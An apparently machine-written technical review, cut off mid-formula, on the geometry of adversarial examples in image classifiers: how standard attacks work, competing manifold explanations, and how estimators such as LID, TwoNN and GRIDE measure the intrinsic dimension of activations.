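# Adversarial activation subspaces and their intrinsic dimensionality in deep networks

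## Adversarial examples, activations and the idea of dimension

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a picture of something else as an ostrich. Several research groups discovered adversarial examples independently in 2013. According to the review of theories in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), there is still no agreed explanation or general cure, and networks remain far less robust than human vision.

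Some researchers try to explain adversarial examples through geometry. A network turns every input into lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space. They propose that adversarial inputs land in regions where points vary in more independent directions than they do around ordinary inputs. The number of independent directions in which the points vary is the region's intrinsic dimension.

### Layers and activations

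A classifier takes an input, such as an image written out as pixel values, and returns a label. A deep network does this with a chain of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the chain as

φ(x) = φ_K(φ_{K−1}( … φ_1(x; W_1) … ); W_K)

where x is the input, K is the number of layers and W_k stands for the weights of layer k, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and replaces every negative result with zero. The vector that comes out is the layer's activation for that input. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, two of the late layers each output 4,096 numbers, and the final layer outputs 1,000, one score per class. These final scores are the logits. The class with the highest logit wins, and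 the decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which they tie.

An image has a position in pixel space and another in the activation space of every layer. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early reason to study these positions rather than the activations of individual units. They collected the images that most strongly activated one unit of a layer and those that most strongly activated a random mixture of units, and the second collection looked as coherent as the first. They judged this by eye, but the result suggested that the information is in the activation space as a whole.

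### How attackers make adversarial examples

The attacker in that paper looked for the smallest perturbation that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixels in their valid range. The search succeeded on every image and every network the team tried. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, perturbations of roughly 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

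Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation with either the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour images, the usual limit is an L∞ norm of 8/255, so each of the 3,072 colour values may change by at most 8 steps out of 255. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 steps has an L2 norm of about 1.7.

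Neither the L2 nor the L∞ norm matches what people see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that L∞ gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to an equal change across the whole picture. Attacks also look different under the two norms. L∞ attacks tend to change every pixel by the same amount, which looks like even static, while L2 attacks put most of the change on and around the object. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) show examples of both in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

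Four kinds of attack come up again and again in the measurements of dimension:

- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The attacker computes how the network's error (its training loss J) responds to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the error: η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it.
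- Iterative attacks repeat small gradient steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the plain version. Projected gradient descent (PGD) belongs to the same family: whenever the accumulated perturbation grows past the permitted size, the attacker pulls it back inside. Some variants stop at the first error and others run for a fixed number of steps.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for a perturbation that is short and also makes a target class win by a chosen margin.
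- AutoAttack runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as safe only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined two self-tuning versions of PGD with two complementary attacks, on the grounds that some classifiers defeat one attack completely and fall to another.

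The margin in the Carlini–Wagner attack needs a closer look, because results about dimension can depend on it. The attacker minimises the squared L2 length of the perturbation plus a multiple of

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

where Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i and t is the target class. The term falls as the target pulls ahead of its nearest rival, and it stops falling once the lead reaches κ, so the attack gains nothing by going further. This κ is the attack confidence. With κ = 0 the example only just fools the network, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that any further slight change may undo the error. Such examples generally lie close to the decision boundary and high-confidence ones lie farther past it, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) explains. Two experiments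 can both use "the Carlini–Wagner attack" and still be measuring points in quite different places.

Researchers mostly use AutoAttack to score defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack's four attacks fail.

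### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

A satellite receiver gives the position of a car on a mountain road as three numbers: latitude, longitude and altitude. But anyone who knows the road needs only one number to locate the car, its distance from the start. The car's position therefore has an ambient dimension of three and an intrinsic dimension of one, however much the road twists.

The same gap is much larger for images. A picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually enters a network as 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate the collection's intrinsic dimension at only 26 to 43. They got 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image, and 7 to 13 for MNIST, which has 784. The ranges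 come from varying how many neighbours the estimate uses.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are all well below the ambient dimension, but the exact figures are uncertain because they vary with the estimator. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied three estimators to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two of them gave 13 to 15 for MNIST and 28 to 32 for CIFAR-10, but the third, which fits flat patches to the data, reversed the order, with 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports about 97 for MNIST, using an estimator based on diffusion models, a type of image generator.

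A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface of any dimension. A road, treated as a line, is a one-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on or near a manifold of far lower dimension than the space around it. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial for images and repeat two arguments in its favour. First, every natural image has close neighbours, which can be reached by changing its brightness or contrast, for example. Second, randomly drawn pixels almost never form a meaningful picture, so natural images must take up a tiny part of the space of possible images.

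Points on this surface are called on-manifold, and points away from it are called off-manifold. Haldar and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 5 that a network classifies as a 3 after either of two attacks. The on-manifold attack changes the digit in a way that could also confuse a person. The off-manifold attack mostly changes faint background values, and a person still sees a 5. Their explanation is that training data determine the decision boundary only where there are data, and elsewhere the boundary is an extrapolation that need not match human judgement.

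### Early pictures of adversarial regions

An adversarial example is rarely an isolated point. It usually belongs to a connected set of points that fool the network in a similar way, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) call an adversarial region in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They and others also call it an adversarial "subspace", though unlike a subspace in linear algebra, it need not be flat. Researchers disagreed from the start about what these regions look like.

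In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested, only as a possibility, that adversarial examples might lie in pockets that are extremely improbable yet present near almost every input, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A number picked at random from an interval is almost surely irrational, but there are rationals arbitrarily close to it. The analogy explains how a network could do well on a test set and still have errors next to every test image. It does not explain why training would produce such an odd arrangement, an objection that Tanay and Griffin later raised.

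A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions and arise because networks are too linear. In a single linear unit with weight vector w, a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε while the shift grows with n, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. On this account, any direction that agrees well enough with the gradient can fool the network, so the adversarial region is wide. When the team moved an image steadily along the fast gradient direction, the network misclassified it over long unbroken stretches.

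They also argued from transfer, the tendency of different networks to fail on the same adversarial examples. They made examples against one network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets whose locations are peculiar to each network.

Later work has cast doubt on the linear explanation itself. Tanay and Griffin observed that a unit's ordinary output w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to that output. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 and found that linear classifiers became no easier to fool. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of local linearity directly and found that networks were markedly less linear along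 the fast gradient direction than along random directions.

The claim that the regions are connected and wide does not depend on that mechanism, and it has held up. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the direction in which the decision boundary was nearest for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then looked for the nearest boundary at right angles to that direction, and so on, up to fifty directions, and sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which contradicts the idea of isolated pockets. The distances leave out directions that would have needed impossible pixel values, which made up as much as 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinarily trained network. They stopped at fifty for lack of computing power, so the true number could be much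 larger.

Tanay and Griffin explained adversarial examples in terms of the data manifold. They argued that a boundary can separate two classes well on the manifold but tilt so that it lies close to the data off the manifold. Tilting the boundary in a direction in which the data hardly vary does not reduce accuracy, so ordinary training does not prevent it, and the boundary can come arbitrarily close to the data. Adversarial examples then lie just off the manifold. Random noise seldom finds them because, among thousands of directions, it seldom points in the right one. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin conjectured that the explanation extends to deep networks.

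Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold model to explain how a deep network gets into this position. In their model, training has two phases. In the quick "clinging" phase, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold and lies almost along it. In the slower "dimpling" phase, training pushes shallow dents into the boundary, in one direction around examples of one class and in the opposite direction around examples of the other, until each example is on its correct side. Shallow dents are easier to make than deep ones, but they leave every image a short distance from the boundary, in a direction roughly perpendicular to the manifold. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and look nothing like the class the network then predicts.

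Their evidence is suggestive but somewhat uneven. In a network training on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off, as the model predicts. They also approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and ran PGD attacks that could move only along this surface or only away from it. Off-manifold attacks needed perturbations at most 3% longer than unrestricted attacks did, while on-manifold attacks needed perturbations about four to six times as long. Part of that gap may arise because the on-manifold attack took steps ten times larger and so could overshoot. The perturbations from unrestricted attacks were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is a random vector in a space with so many off-manifold directions, and the attack exceeded that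 baseline only on CIFAR-10.

Not all studies find that attacks have to leave the data manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that examples built to stay approximately on the manifold fooled networks more often than off-manifold ones. Because nobody can observe the manifold, all such work relies on an approximation of it, and different approximations may well give different results.

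### The claim about dimension

If adversarial examples tend to lie off the manifold, the region around one might have a much higher dimension than the region around the image it came from. A natural image varies along the few directions of the manifold, whereas a perturbation may change every coordinate at once. Ma and colleagues applied this reasoning to activations and reported higher estimated dimension for adversarial examples than for natural ones, with a gap that widened in deeper layers. The argument about pixel space does not guarantee this result, because each layer stretches and flattens its input, so a difference at the input could grow or vanish in later layers.

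The claim matters to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, because a fooled network's output gives little sign of the error. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A higher dimension in the activations would be a geometric sign that something had gone wrong, which an observer could detect without knowing the right answer.

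## Choosing which set of points to measure

Dimension belongs to a set of points, and an adversarial example is a single point. Anyone who wants to measure "the dimension of adversarial examples" has to decide which points to put in the set. For most methods they also need a reference sample, the points among which an estimator looks for neighbours. Researchers have made at least five different choices:

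| Object | Space | Reference sample | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the network at one input | Input | None | A count of successful perturbations |
| Cloud of adversarial activations | Activations of one layer | The other adversarial activations | TwoNN or participation ratio |
| One adversarial point relative to natural points | Activations of one layer | Natural activations | LID |
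| Everything the network confidently assigns to a class | Input | Other inputs that the network assigns to the class | Participation ratio or TwoNN |
| Cloud of loss gradients | Gradients with respect to the weights | Other gradients in the cloud | TwoNN or maximum likelihood |

TwoNN estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The participation ratio measures how many linear directions account for the variance of a cloud of points. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the share of data within a given distance of one point grows as that distance increases. Researchers usually estimate it by maximum likelihood. In language models, a cloud of activations can come from one prompt, with one point per token (a word or part of a word).

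### Counting orthogonal directions at one input

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made the first direct count of adversarial dimensions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They wanted to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, and reasoned that two networks' adversarial regions are more likely to overlap if both regions have many dimensions.

Their method starts from the gradient g of the loss at one input. They allow perturbations r up to an L2 length ε and ask for a rise in the loss of at least γ, enough to change the label. For small perturbations the rise is roughly r·g. The task is then to find as many perpendicular vectors r₁, …, r_k as possible with

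‖r_i‖₂ ≤ ε and r_i·g ≥ γ.

A perturbation straight along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖. Let α = γ/(ε‖g‖), the fraction of that maximum rise that each perturbation has to achieve. The largest possible number of perpendicular perturbations is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where d is the number of input coordinates. The upper limit comes from Pythagoras' theorem: the squared components of g along k perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than ‖g‖², and each must be at least α²‖g‖². To reach the limit, take k perpendicular vectors and rotate them together until all of them make the same angle with g. If half of the maximum rise is enough to fool the network, there are four such directions, and if a tenth is enough there are 100.

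The number of directions therefore grows with the square of the permitted length and falls with the square of the required increase in loss. The published formula for α is inverted, and the paper's verbal summary reverses both relationships, but the lemma and its proof are correct.

The γ needed to change a label isn't known in advance, so the team tried several values, ran the resulting perturbations through the network and kept the value that produced the most errors. The counts therefore include only perturbations that fooled the network. On MNIST, with ε set to 5, they found an average of 44 directions per input in a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable inputs. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network, which is the "~25" in the paper's abstract. For a pair of convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, 15 directions fooled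 the first network and only about two of those also fooled the second.

They also tested malware detectors on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that they described with 1,000 yes-or-no features. They chose separate groups of up to ten influential features and flipped one group at a time. Because the groups had no features in common, the changes were perpendicular. On average, 42 groups fooled the first network and 22 fooled the second, while flipping ten random features caused no extra errors. They did not check that every altered malicious app would still be malicious.

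These counts depend heavily on the search method. On the same MNIST network, a method that searched only where the network is exactly linear found 2.6 directions on average instead of 44.

A count of adversarial directions also depends on the length limit, and means little without it. A limit of 5 is generous for MNIST. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it comes to about 0.18 per pixel, three times the size Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool their networks. Paiton and colleagues found that perturbations along the tenth perpendicular direction reduced their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95% to 84% at a length of 0.1, to 10% at 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. With adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it, accuracy along the tenth direction was still 87% at 0.5.

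Paiton and colleagues also object that the 2017 team clipped pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1, because clipping a vector changes its direction. They checked 100 MNIST images, found no pair of clipped perturbations that was still exactly perpendicular, and concluded that the subspaces were ill-defined. That conclusion may be a little harsh, since vectors can be independent without being perpendicular. But their own search, which required perpendicular directions and valid pixels, found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 MNIST images, even though it set no limit on the length of the perturbations. They think the number is lower than for CIFAR-10 because most MNIST pixels are close to the limits of the valid range.

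To first order, the 44 perpendicular directions in the construction raise the loss only through their components along the same gradient, so they are also not 44 separate weaknesses. When k is 44, each direction is at an angle of about 81 degrees to the gradient.

A mixture of these directions is also not necessarily adversarial. In a linear model, a perturbation and its reverse cannot both raise the loss, so the part of the span that fools the network is closer to a cone than to a subspace. When Tramèr and colleagues drew random perturbations of length 5 from the span, 99% fooled the first fully connected network and 89% fooled the second. They do not state whether the mixtures could include negative coefficients. If they could, a linear model would allow a success rate of at most half, so both networks must have been strongly nonlinear at that distance.

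### Few shared directions, many local ones

Researchers find much smaller dimensions when they look for the subspace in which attacks have most of their effect. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that a seven-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional input accounts for much of the perturbations. Removing the part of each perturbation in this subspace eliminated about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while removing a random seven-dimensional subspace eliminated almost none of it.

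A result in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explains why perturbations confined to a random subspace have so little effect. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space typically contains about √(k/d) of a gradient's length, which is 9% when k = 7 and d = 784. An attacker confined to such a subspace would need a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker's for the same first-order effect. This fits the finding in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) that attacks still succeed when the attacker can change only some of the input dimensions, but become harder as that share shrinks.

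A well-chosen subspace can do far better if the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions. If the best k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a share s of the gradients' squared length, then according to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, it contains at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for all but (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the inputs. With s = 0.9, the subspace contains at least half of the gradient's length for about 87% of inputs.

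The dimension can vary widely with the set of points measured, even for a linear classifier with two classes and 784 input dimensions. The gradients at all inputs lie along one line, so they span one dimension. For an image at distance 1 from the decision boundary and a length limit of 5, the lemma gives 5² = 25 perpendicular directions that reach the boundary. The misclassified region is half of the whole space, so its dimension is 784. All three numbers are correct, and someone could call any of them the dimension of the adversarial subspace.

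### Neighbours from another set

Ma and colleagues define the theoretical LID of an adversarial point as the dimension of the adversarial region around it. Their algorithm, however, takes the point's neighbours only from a batch of natural examples, so its estimates describe how natural activations are arranged around the adversarial point.

The effect of this choice can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose natural activations are spread evenly over a flat m-dimensional sheet, and an adversarial activation lies at height h above it. A ball of radius r around that activation cuts the sheet in a smaller ball of radius √(r² − h²). The share of natural points within distance r is then proportional to (r² − h²)^(m/2), and the definition of LID gives

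LID(r) = m · r² / (r² − h²)

for r greater than h. On the sheet, where h is zero, the value is m. For a 20-dimensional sheet and a point at height 1, it is about 27 at a distance of 2 and about 56 at a distance of 1.25. Moving the point off the sheet has raised its LID even though the sheet still has 20 dimensions and the adversarial set contains just one point. A high LID relative to natural points can therefore be a sign of distance from the natural data.

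Measuring a set of adversarial examples on its own can give quite different results. The fast gradient sign method shifts each image by one of a finite number of fixed vectors, so it splits the natural data into pieces and moves each piece as a block. This cannot raise the data's true dimension, but an estimate from a limited sample may still be higher because the splits change which points are neighbours. An attack that starts from a random perturbation, as PGD often does, can add dimensions, so the dimension of the adversarial set then partly reflects the random starting points.

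### Regions defined by the network's output

A more basic limit on what the dimension of an adversarial region can reveal is that, for a continuous network, the region has the same dimension as the input space. Suppose such a network mislabels an input because a wrong class's logit exceeds the right one's by some margin. A small enough change to the input cannot close that margin, so the network also mislabels every input within some small ball around the first one, and that ball extends in every direction of the input space.

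The same reasoning works for any strict inequality on the output of a continuous network. The inputs that satisfy it form an open set, meaning that each one is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also satisfy it. An open set with at least one member has the same dimension as the input space. This follows from the definitions and is not a published finding. It treats pixel values as continuous, although image files store only 256 levels per colour channel.

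The argument also applies to natural images. A correctly labelled photograph has a ball of correctly labelled inputs around it, so in pixel space the correctly labelled region has the same dimension as the adversarial region. The low estimates for natural images describe where photographs tend to fall within correctly labelled regions. When Ma and colleagues contrast the dimension of the data manifold with that of the adversarial region, they compare a property of the data with a property of the classifier.

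Salvatore and colleagues study a network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that it assigns to a class with high confidence. They define it by a strict inequality, a probability above 0.9, so for CIFAR-10 its dimension is 3,072 whenever it has any members. Any estimate below that describes how the sampled points are spread inside the set, which depends on how they were drawn. For one standard network, their samples gave a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a TwoNN estimate of at least 500, which they treat as a lower bound because TwoNN would need far more samples at such high dimensions. They drew each point by starting from uniform random noise, following the gradient towards the class and stopping once the probability passed the threshold. Uniform noise has equal variance in all 3,072 directions, so if the points move only a short way before passing the threshold, they keep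 most of their initial spread. Points that started from photographs could give a much lower estimate for the same set.

Activations need separate treatment because a layer can flatten a ball of inputs, for example by replacing negative values with zero, so the activations may have fewer dimensions than the inputs. The amount of flattening can vary between regions of input space, so activations from natural and adversarial regions could differ in true dimension, and either could be higher.

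### Why opposite results can both be right

Ma and colleagues report a higher dimension for adversarial examples, while *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) reports a lower one. *GradID* measures the dimension of a set of loss gradients, one per input, each describing how the loss would respond to changes in the network's weights. Razmjoo and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs sit in steep, narrow parts of the loss surface, which confines their gradients to fewer directions.

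A gradient cloud is not a copy of the activation cloud. For the weights of a standard classifier's final layer, the gradient is

(p − y)hᵀ

where h is the activation entering that layer, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The gradients thus depend on the network's errors as well as on its activations. Two groups of inputs whose activations have the same dimension can have gradient clouds of different dimensions.

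The same adversarial activations can have a higher or lower dimension than natural ones, depending on which points they are measured against. Suppose a thousand adversarial activations lie on a straight line parallel to the earlier 20-dimensional sheet of natural activations, at height 1. Each adversarial point has an LID of about 27 when measured against natural neighbours at a distance of 2, compared with 20 for a natural point. But when the adversarial points are measured against one another, their dimension is one.

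## Estimating intrinsic dimension from activations

Once researchers have chosen their points, they need to estimate a dimension from the distances between them. Most estimators in this field are based on how fast volume grows with distance.

### From volume growth to LID

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the volume of a ball grows as r to the power m. Two radii r₁ and r₂ with their volumes V₁ and V₂ are therefore enough to recover the dimension:

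m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

The number of activations in a ball is a good substitute for the volume they occupy, which nobody can measure, if they are about equally dense throughout the ball. Suppose 10 activations lie within distance 1 of a given activation and 80 lie within distance 2. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 8, so the dimension is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3, however many coordinates the layer has.

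Houle (2017), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality I*, gives the exact version for a single point. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of it. Apply the formula for m to r and a slightly larger distance, with F in place of volume, and let the gap between the two distances shrink to zero. The result is

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

where F′(r) is the rate at which F rises with distance. LID(r) is roughly the percentage by which the share of data grows when the distance grows by 1%. If F(r) is a constant times r to the power m, the formula gives m at every distance. The LID of the point itself is the limit as r goes to zero. The data do not have to lie on a manifold, and the result does not have to be a whole number.

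The definition requires F(r) to be positive, so the limit exists only if there are data arbitrarily close to the point. An adversarial activation that lies off the natural data has no neighbours that close, so an estimate can only describe LID at the distance of its nearest natural neighbours.

### The maximum-likelihood estimate

To get an estimate from a finite sample, assume that F follows a power law up to some distance w, so that F(r) is proportional to (r/w) to the power m. For n observed distances below w, the log-likelihood is

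n ln m + (m − 1) Σ ln(r_i/w) − n ln w

Its derivative with respect to m is zero when m equals minus the inverse of the mean of ln(r_i/w). In practice researchers take the k nearest neighbours and use the distance to the last of them, r_k, as w:

estimated LID = − [ (1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k) ]⁻¹, summing from i = 1 to k

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived essentially this formula by treating the data near a point as a Poisson process, in which points are scattered independently at a constant density. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, derived it from extreme value theory, the statistics of the smallest and largest values in a sample. Nearest-neighbour distances are the smallest in a sample of distances, and under mild conditions the small values of a continuous distribution approximately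 follow a power law. Statisticians already knew the formula as the Hill estimator.

Here is the calculation for two points, A and B, with k = 5:

| Neighbour | Distance from A | ln(r_i/r₅) | Distance from B | ln(r_i/r₅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.916 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.511 | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
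| Mean | | −0.652 | | −0.080 |
| Estimated LID | | 1.5 | | 12.5 |

B's neighbours are concentrated near the outer edge of its neighbourhood, which is typical of high dimension. In 12.5 dimensions, about 6% of a ball's volume lies within 80% of its radius, compared with 72% in 1.5 dimensions.

The LID formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying all the distances by ten would not change the estimate. LID therefore measures something different from density. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a natural and an adversarial point that each have 50 nearby neighbours at a mean distance of 0.19. The estimated LID is 1.53 for the natural point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

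The last neighbour always contributes zero, since the formula compares its distance with itself, so five neighbours give only four informative terms. Levina and Bickel divide by k − 1, which lowers the estimates for A and B to 1.2 and 10. They also show that dividing by k − 2 gives the right answer on average under ideal conditions, which would lower the estimates further, to 0.9 and 7.5. Ma and colleagues divide by k, as do Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*.

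Dividing by k makes the estimate too high by a factor of k/(k − 2) on average, again under ideal conditions. The overestimate is 67% for k = 5, 11% for k = 20 and 2% for k = 100. The factor is the same for every point, so it doesn't affect a comparison between natural and adversarial examples in one experiment, but it matters when comparing numbers from two papers.

Random error is larger when k is small. With the k − 2 version, Levina and Bickel give the variance as m²/(k − 3). The standard error is then 71% of the true dimension for k = 5, so the five-neighbour example illustrates the arithmetic but would be nearly useless as a measurement. The standard error falls to 24% for k = 20 and 10% for k = 100.

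### The method of moments

The same power law gives an even simpler estimate. If distances below w follow it, their mean is w · m/(m + 1), so

m = r̄ / (w − r̄)

where r̄ is the mean distance. Point A has a mean distance of 0.6, which gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Point B has a mean of 0.926, which gives 0.926/0.074, or 12.5 again.

Amsaleg and colleagues call this the method of moments, and it also works with the mean of squared distances or higher powers. They show that the random error grows with the power, which favours the plain mean. *Class MOMEstimator* in the ELKI data-mining library uses the plain mean. When Amsaleg's team simulated distances with known dimensions of 2, 8, 32 and 128, the maximum-likelihood and moment estimators varied less and converged faster than the other local estimators they tried.

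### From single points to a whole set

LID is defined at a single point, but researchers often want one estimate for a whole point cloud. Levina and Bickel average the estimates from each point. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later suggested averaging the inverses of those estimates and then inverting the result. For A and B, the first method gives 7.0 and the second gives 2.7.

If all the points have the same dimension, averaging the inverses is the better choice, because maximum likelihood gives this average for the pooled data. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) derives it this way, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes it as the usual approach.

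A single estimate of intrinsic dimension doesn't show any variation in dimension between points. Amsaleg and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimensionality at 10,000 MNIST digits, using 1,000 neighbours for each, and found a mean of about 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Pope and colleagues used far fewer neighbours and got higher estimates, from 7 to 13.

### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which estimates a single intrinsic dimension for a set of points. It uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours.

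The distribution of this ratio follows from a short argument. Suppose the density is constant out to the second neighbour. Inside the ball of radius r₂ there is exactly one other point, the first neighbour, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The ratio μ exceeds some number x when the first neighbour is within r₂/x of the centre. A ball of that radius has (1/x)^d of the volume, where d is the dimension, so

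P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

This is a Pareto law that does not depend on the density, so it is the same in crowded and sparse parts of the data. Facco and colleagues prove it differently, using the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.

If F(μ) is the share of ratios no larger than μ, then taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − F(μ)) = d · ln μ, a straight line with slope d. The fitting procedure is as follows:

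1. Find r₁ and r₂ for each of the N points and compute μ.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest and give the i-th one the value F = i/N.
3. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ.
4. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios.
5. Fit a straight line through the origin and read off its slope.

The largest ratio must be discarded regardless, because its F is 1, which makes log(1 − F) infinite. Discarding the rest of the top tenth protects the fit against isolated points, whose second neighbour may be much farther away than their first. Facco and colleagues tested this on sets of 2,500 points. For a 20-dimensional set with many outlying points, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the top tenth. The estimates changed little for better-behaved data. A uniform 14-dimensional cube gave 14.09 and 13.91, and a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, gave 2.01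 both times.

A quick version of the estimate needs only the median ratio μ. Setting F to one half gives d = ln 2 / ln μ, which also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). By the same formula, the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100. High dimensions are therefore hard to measure, because a small disturbance to the distances can change a high estimate a lot.

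TwoNN is closely related to the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Schulte and Rügamer treat it as the special case k = 2. With the divisor k − 1, point A alone would give 1/ln 2 = 1.4 and point B would give 1/ln 1.125 = 8.5. A single ratio is too noisy to rely on, but using n independent ratios reduces the standard error to about 1/√n of the dimension, or 2% for 2,500 points.

### GRIDE and the problem of noise

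The advantage of using two neighbours is that the density has to be constant only over a very small region, as *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2024) notes in comparing TwoNN with methods that use more neighbours. The drawback is that random noise can account for most of the variation between points at very short distances, and it usually varies in every direction.

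GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, uses neighbours farther out. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, replace r₂/r₁ with the ratio of the distances to neighbours n₂ and n₁, usually with n₂ = 2n₁. At constant density this ratio has the probability density

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [ μ^((n₂−1)d+1) · B(n₂−n₁, n₁) ]

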